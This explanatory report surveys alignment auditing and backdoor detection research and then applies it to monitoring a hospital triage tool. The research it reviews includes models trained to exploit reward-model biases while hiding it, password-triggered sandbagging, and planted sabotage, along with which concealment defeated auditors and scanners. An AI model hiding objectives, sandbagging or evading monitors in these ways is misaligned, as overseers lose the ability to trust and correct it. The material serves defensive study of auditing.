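*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their mistakes. (A reward model scores a language model's answers during training.) The researchers first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, which listed 52 biases that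 all reward models were said to share. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Someone chatting with this model might notice the chocolate but would struggle to work out the reason for it, which was written in plain English in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier versions of this audit depended crucially on access to that data.

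People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and using tools that read the model's internal activity were both key to finding the objective.

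Even the internal tools may have worked because of the data. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes. Agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one that was not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have worked essentially as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

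Their own newer tool did help agents that had no access to the training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that these agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, four to five times the rate of the baselines. When agents could search the text from the first training stage, the tool gave no benefit, because a query such as "reward model" found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with data from both stages expected the cause to lie in the later training, mostly looked there, and did worse than agents with only the first stage's text.

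### Tests on many models

Testing one planted objective gives little evidence about others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by combining 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of training them in and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

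| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Control of the prompt format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the agent has begun, with a helper model | Control of the prompt format | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | Control of the prompt format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
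| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | Chat | 30.9% |
| Pushing internal activity towards honesty | The model's internals | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without this helper, agents often ignored their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text completion, they never used it.

One of the behaviours resembles the fault in the district because it affected only some people. The model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. Agents using ordinary chat rarely discovered this, and tools that read the model's internals did not help. When a helper model made the target write users' messages, the target wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agents then compared how it treated different people. With this method, they identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on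 models given the weaker of the two kinds of training against confessing.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Average success across tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker concealment training. It was 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read the models' internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the hardest.

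The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help using the tools. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### Audits that include clean models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed two harmless models with three they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An automated program produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who had two hours to judge the models classified all five correctly.

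The program's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The program had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but the averages hid it, much as the hospital's overall sensitivity hides the district's. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The task was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

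In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditors' task much harder. One team built five models to defeat the auditors. Two were built to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

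Reading transcripts failed because the builders had trained the underperforming models to imitate a genuinely weaker model. Linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity, did better and correctly indicated deception in one model. But the double negatives also caused false positives, and the auditors could not tell which positive results to trust.

In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both underperforming models. It sometimes also improved the harmless models, so the auditors still got only two of five right. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove hidden underperformance, even when nobody can tell whether a model has any.

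### Scanners for backdoors

A scanner examines a downloaded model for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's looks for three signals:

- **Attention.** A language model calculates how strongly each part of a prompt influences the next word. When a prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest. Its output also becomes far less varied, because one planted response replaces many possible ones.
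- **Leaked training text.** Language models memorise some of their training data. Given only the markers that normally surround a conversation, backdoored models tend to reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Approximate triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a misspelled version, often works too, so the scanner does not have to guess it exactly.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text and picks out suspicious phrases. It then tries the phrases on the model, scores them by how strongly they produce these signals and returns a ranked list. The scan requires the model's files, so it does not work on a model that the hospital rents through an API.

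*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with one fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

The scanner did less well when the planted behaviour was to write insecure code, which can take many forms. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of six such models. A trigger based on meaning may be even harder to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's assumption about leaked text,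 not the complete scanner.

Another approach is to examine how further training changed a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that compares these changes with those in clean models and flags a model if any of its changes are more extreme. The scanner flagged every backdoored model in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained with smaller steps than the clean models used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the scanner still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. Someone who downloads a model may not know how its makers trained it, so other differences in training could cause false alarms that nobody has yet corrected for.

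An investigator without the model's files can search for triggers using only its outputs, but with much less success. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this by repeatedly feeding each of six models its own output as input. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts on backdoored models and gave 2 false alarms in 1,185 attempts on clean ones. If attempts were independent, an investigator would need about 137 for a 95% chance of finding a trigger, and the same number of attempts on a clean model would have about a 21% chance of producing a false alarm.

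The theorem on undetectable backdoors implies that no scanner can certify every model as clean. All of these scanners also look for triggers, and a tool poisoned to miss ordinary patients from the district may not have one.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Scanners look for particular signs, but an investigator often does not know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into text that a person can read. One language model receives the list of numbers, h, that represents the activity at one point in a text, and writes a description. A second model reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers as ĥ. Training reduces the average of

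‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. A description that leaves out important information makes reconstruction harder, so training favours informative ones.

This tool helped Anthropic trace a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker before any plausible clue appeared. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

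The descriptions are not proof on their own. They often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, such as a quotation that does not appear in it. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur at several neighbouring points are more reliable than those that do not. The researchers could check claims about the text against the text itself, but nobody can check a claim about what the model believed in the same way. They also think a model might contain a backdoor whose trigger it cannot describe.

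The tool is also limited by the computation it needs. It generates about 500 tokens for each point it describes, so covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training it for one open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after an initial round of training.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team now uses such methods. The team used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work, but has shifted towards research that could, within about 18 months, help with safety. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary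 line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from complete explanations a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

These monitors are more useful once investigators know what to watch for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with planted triggers that made them switch from English to French or German. Internal features distinguished prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so it could be used to raise an alarm even if turning it off would not stop the behaviour.

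### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

Almost all of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted, and a real attacker's work may be harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives the best evidence for this. It compared the internal activity of 33 test models, each trained further on one narrow subject, with that of the original models. The differences revealed the subject even when the models were reading unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many subjects and aims, and would probably leave much weaker traces.

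The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training of test models. When *AuditBench* used conversations to train behaviours into models, half the examples were ordinary chats. Those models were harder to audit than the ones trained on documents, but the two groups also differed in other ways, so the mixing may not be the reason.

Some real attacks may closely resemble the test models. Someone who downloads a public model, trains it briefly on poisoned examples and uploads it again has also done narrow training, which could leave the same traces. The test models are less likely to resemble an attack that plants documents in the web text from which a model first learns. Such an attacker may also know how the scanners work. The scanner that reads weight changes still worked when the researchers disguised the backdoor, but their disguise did not alter the layers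 where the signal was strongest.

Taylor and colleagues' audit answers part of the objection, because the people who built its models were trying to keep the auditors from finding the fault. The auditors' poor results support the worry that success against undisguised faults will not carry over to faults hidden by a determined attacker. However, the builders trained the underperformance directly into their models, which may have made it harder to find than a fault that arises by accident. Deception might also be easier to detect in a model that reasons in writing about how to deceive its auditors.

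The objection that researchers tested the scanner on unrepresentative models weakens a clean result much more than a positive one, because a hospital can check a positive result on its own tool. If the scanner finds a possible trigger, the hospital can add it to the records of 20 urgent patients whom the tool normally flags and run the tool again. If the flags disappear, and adding other phrases of the same length does not remove them, the backdoor is real.

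## Combining the checks and acting on an alarm

Every check misses some faults, and doctors have limited time for reviews. The hospital therefore needs a plan for which checks to run, when to raise an alarm and what to do next.

### Choosing checks that fail for different reasons

The plan starts with the distortions that would do the most harm. Each one gets at least two checks.

| Distortion | Checks | How each check could fail |
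|---|---|---|
| New kinds of patients or illness in one district | Chart of the district's flags; hand review | The number of flags stays the same; doctors share the tool's assumptions |
| The supplier changes the model | Planted records; chart of flags | The records don't resemble the affected patients; the change adds as many flags as it removes |
| The tool has always predicted the wrong thing | Hand review; ambulance ratings compared across districts | Doctors share the tool's assumptions; the affected patients arrive on their own |
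| Someone suppresses flags | Ambulance ratings; hand review | The attacker can edit both sets of records; very few patients are affected |

A second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first, as with two models that make the same errors. For example, the chart and the planted records may both depend on the same log of flags, so an error in that log could make both checks unreliable.

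Fast checks and accurate ones also tend to use different information. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in use at a large health care organisation. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning of trouble, while checks based on outcomes lagged because outcomes took time to arrive. These are associations from one organisation, but they support pairing a quick check of the data with a slower check of outcomes.

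### Reviews, delays and missed patients

Suppose the hospital serves 20 districts of equal size, and the fault halves the tool's sensitivity in one of them, adding two missed urgent patients a day. Every alarm leads doctors to review 100 more patients from the district concerned. The hospital runs four checks:

- Every night, it sends 40 stored records of urgent patients from each district through the tool.
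- Every day, it updates a cumulative-sum chart of the flags in each district, with the alarm threshold h at 15.
- Every month, it compares the flags with the ambulance ratings in each district.
- Every week, doctors review 200 random patients, ten from each district. They judge a district's results once they have about ten urgent cases, which takes ten weeks.

The table shows how long each check alone would take to detect the fault. The weekly reviews include following up on false alarms.

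| Check | Reviews a week | Average delay | Extra urgent patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted records | 0 | 1 day | 2 |
| Chart of flags | 24 | 15 days | 29 |
| Ambulance ratings | 9 | 24 days | 49 |
| Random hand review | 207 | 12 weeks | 168 |

The first row applies only if the model or software has changed, because stored records cannot show a change in the patients. The second applies only if the number of flags falls.

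At ten minutes each, 240 reviews a week take 40 hours, or one doctor's full working week. Most of that time goes to the random sample, which is the slowest check. The hospital still needs it because it covers patients who did not come by ambulance and can find missed patients even when the number of flags looks normal. Halving the sample would save about 17 hours a week but double the average delay to 24 weeks.

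### Setting the alarm threshold by cost

Many monitoring systems start from a fixed false alarm rate. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) did this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* for two commercial AI products that read chest X-rays. For each finding, such as a particular abnormality, they simulated 5,000 sequences of results from a stable product and set the threshold so that about 5% of the sequences would raise an alarm.

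A 5% rate is easy to explain, but it takes no account of how much harm a late alarm would do. The hospital can instead choose the threshold that minimises

faults per year × patients missed per fault × V + false alarms per year × reviews per alarm,

where V is the number of reviews the hospital would be willing to do to prevent one missed urgent patient. The table applies this to the charts of flags in all 20 districts.

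| Threshold h | Average delay | Extra patients missed per fault | False alarms a year | Follow-up reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 days | 17 | 78 | 7,800 |
| 12 | 12 days | 23 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 15 | 15 days | 29 | 13 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 20 days | 39 | 3 | 300 |

If one such fault occurs each year, lowering h from 20 to 15 adds about 100 reviews for each missed patient it prevents. Lowering it from 15 to 12 adds about 300 per patient, and from 12 to 9 about 800. A hospital with a V of 200 would therefore choose 15.

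The answer depends on how common faults are, which the hospital can only guess at first. If a fault occurs once every five years, lowering h from 20 to 15 requires about 500 extra reviews per patient, and the hospital should keep h at 20. The formula also leaves out alert fatigue. Staff who get 78 false alarms for every real one may stop investigating alarms properly.

### Confirming the alarm on fresh cases

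With h at 15 and one fault a year, there are about 13 false alarms for each real one, so doctors need to check whether the tool is missing more patients before anyone tries to repair it.

As in an audit, the check should use fresh cases, in this case patients who arrived after the alarm, because the district may have had few flags by chance on the days that triggered it. The next 100 patients from the district take two days to arrive and include about ten urgent ones. As before, doctors confirm the fault if the tool caught five or fewer of these. This rule confirms 83% of real faults and 3.3% of false alarms, so about two in three confirmed alarms are real. If a second sample of the same size also confirms the fault, the probability that it is real rises to 98%.

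The second sample takes another two days, during which four more patients would be missed if the fault were real. The hospital should therefore start protecting the district's patients after the first confirmation and take the second sample during the investigation. If the first sample does not confirm the fault, staff should keep the chart running without resetting it to zero, because the review misses 17% of real faults.

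### Finding the cause by replay

Once doctors have confirmed the fault, engineers can test whether the tool itself has changed. They run 200 stored records of district patients from the reference period through both a stored version of the tool and the live one. Suppose the stored version flags 34 patients, and the live one drops eight of those flags and adds none. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.008 for a split this uneven, so the model or the software around it has probably changed.

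If the tool uses a language model, engineers should run the stored version twice on the same cases to see how often its answers differ. A hospital that rents the model may have no stored version to run, but it can compare the live answers with those it recorded in the reference period.

Replaying the records from two points helps locate the change. Engineers can start with the original patient record, which passes through all the code lists and conversions, or with the converted data the model received at the time.

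| Starting from the patient record | Starting from the converted data | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Flags differ | Flags differ | The model, its settings, or the software after it |
| Flags differ | Flags match | The code lists and conversions before the model |
| Flags match | Flags match | The recent data, or the patients themselves |

If everything matches but the tool has become less accurate, staff compare recent records with the original measurements, such as the ambulance crew's own copy of the temperature. A mismatch means an instrument, a person or a data feed has introduced an error. If the measurements are right, the patients or their illnesses may have changed.

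The tool may also have been this bad all along. Doctors check this by reviewing some district patients from the reference period. If the tool was already missing most of the urgent ones, the fault is old, and its developers may have trained it to predict the wrong thing.

Matching flags do not rule out every software fault. As the Claude incidents showed, a fault may affect only some servers or appear only after a session has been idle. If someone planted a backdoor before the hospital stored its copy, both the copy and the live tool will contain it. Engineers should also replay the records of patients the tool recently missed, several times and by the same route as live records.

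### Looking for signs of intent

A fault that benefits a small group is one reason to suspect tampering. A broken code list harms whoever happens to have an affected code, but a fault that approves loans only for one broker's clients benefits someone who could have arranged it. Investigators should also look for unexplained edits, such as a threshold change with no matching request, and for faults that disappear during announced tests and return afterwards.

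All of these can have innocent explanations. Engineers forget to record changes, and one of the bugs in Claude appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Suppose 1% of faults are deliberate, and 60% of deliberate faults disappear under test, compared with 5% of accidental ones. If a fault disappears under test, the probability that it is deliberate rises from 1% to about 11%. These rates are invented, but they show why one sign justifies closer investigation but not an accusation.

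### Preserving evidence before repairs

Reinstalling the tool or correcting a code list can erase the only record of what went wrong. Before repairing anything, engineers should copy the model, its settings and instructions, the code lists, the change logs, and the inputs and outputs. They should calculate a hash of each copy and store it where nobody who could have caused the fault can edit it. Staff can start assessing the district's patients by hand while engineers make the copies, so copying should not delay protection.

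The data must also still exist. In the study by Luis and colleagues, the monitoring platform kept its raw data for 30 days. The researchers extracted the data from one of the two sites after that period, so they could not re-analyse its image quality or the AI products' outputs.

A 30-day limit would also be too short for the hospital, because its random review takes 12 weeks on average, and sometimes much longer, to detect the fault. Records kept for a year would almost always cover the start of the fault. But patient records are sensitive, so the hospital would have to restrict who can see them.

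### What to do in the meantime

While engineers look for the cause, the hospital can fall back on an earlier version, restrict the tool's use or suspend it.

| Measure | Extra work in the example | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Fall back on the stored version | Almost none | Replay shows that the live version changed, and doctors have checked that the stored one was sound |
| Restrict: staff assess every patient from the district | About 44 reviews a day, or 7 hours | The fault affects only the district |
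| Suspend: staff assess every patient in the hospital | 830 reviews a day, or 138 hours | Nobody knows how far the fault extends, or someone may still be tampering |

Reverting to an old version does not help if the patients have changed, since that version would miss the same people. Suspending the tool without a replacement could do more harm than the fault, because the faulty tool still flags 78 urgent patients a day and misses two more than it did before the fault. If the hospital cannot spare 138 hours a day, it needs a simpler substitute that it has already tested, such as a score nurses can calculate from a few measurements.

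The hospital should decide in advance who may take these steps, including at night. It should end them only after the repaired tool has passed a hand review of new patients from the district.

### Reviewing past decisions

Repairing the tool does not help the patients it has already missed. To find them, the hospital first estimates when the fault began, using the change logs and the last day the chart was at zero. It can narrow the estimate by replaying stored records from different dates. If the evidence is unclear, the hospital should choose the earlier date.

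Suppose the chart detected the fault after 15 days and confirmation took two more. In those 17 days, the tool left about 740 patients from the district unflagged, 51 of whom needed urgent review. If a sound version of the tool exists, the hospital can run all 740 through it. That version should flag the roughly 34 patients missed because of the fault, and doctors can contact them first. Doctors should then review the rest, since even a sound tool would have missed the other 17 patients who needed urgent review.

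If the cause was a new illness, there may be no sound version to use, and doctors would have to review all 740 records, which would take about 123 hours. The hospital should also warn the supplier, because other hospitals may be using the same tool.

### What practitioners find difficult

Many organisations do not have such a plan. At workshops described by Rao and colleagues, practitioners said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly, who was responsible for fixing it and where to report it. They also wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review.

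Cost was another barrier. Some participants said that suppliers would not build monitoring until customers wanted it, and others had trouble hiring qualified staff. Records can be scattered across many computers, and suppliers may release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. One participant described waiting months for approval to study a system in use.

The NIST report draws on workshops with more than 250 participants and on the research literature, but it does not measure how common each problem is. It also focuses on generative AI, so some of the difficulties may be smaller for a simple triage score.

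### How many US hospitals monitor their tools

Only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after putting it into use in 2024, according to Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. The figure comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which analysed a national survey by the American Hospital Association.

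The government's own report on that survey shows that the figure means something narrower. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give these answers from hospitals that used predictive AI:

| Models evaluated or monitored after being put into use | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| All or most | 58% |
| Some or few | 20% |
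| Don't know | 18% |

About 79% of these hospitals monitored at least some of their models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and found that 53.3% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models. They also counted hospitals whose models were not part of the electronic record system.

Hospitals with fewer resources probably monitor less. Chang and colleagues report that 38% of independent hospitals monitored all or most of their models, compared with 62% of those in larger health systems.

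These figures probably overstate how many hospitals could detect a fault in one district. The survey asked what share of models the hospital had evaluated or monitored, but not how or how often. A hospital that checked overall accuracy once a year could answer "all models" and still miss such a fault. Only 51% of hospitals responded, although the researchers weighted the answers to adjust for nonresponse.

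Hospitals have also started using many more AI tools since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier.

### Legal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems. These cover monitoring, record-keeping and incident reporting, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them.

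The European Commission now says that the rules for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and employment in the first group and medical devices in the second. Existing product safety law continues to apply to medical devices in the meantime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment also changes the monitoring requirements.

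Conteh and colleagues describe the US FDA's oversight of AI devices as centred on review before sale, and they count weak monitoring afterwards among four gaps in regulation. US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but someone must first connect the harm to the device. If the triage tool never flagged a patient, the case may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. The reporting rules do not cover tools outside the legal definition of a device.

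Accreditation may fill part of the gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. Its standards include monitoring how safely AI tools perform, according to HIT Consultant (2026).
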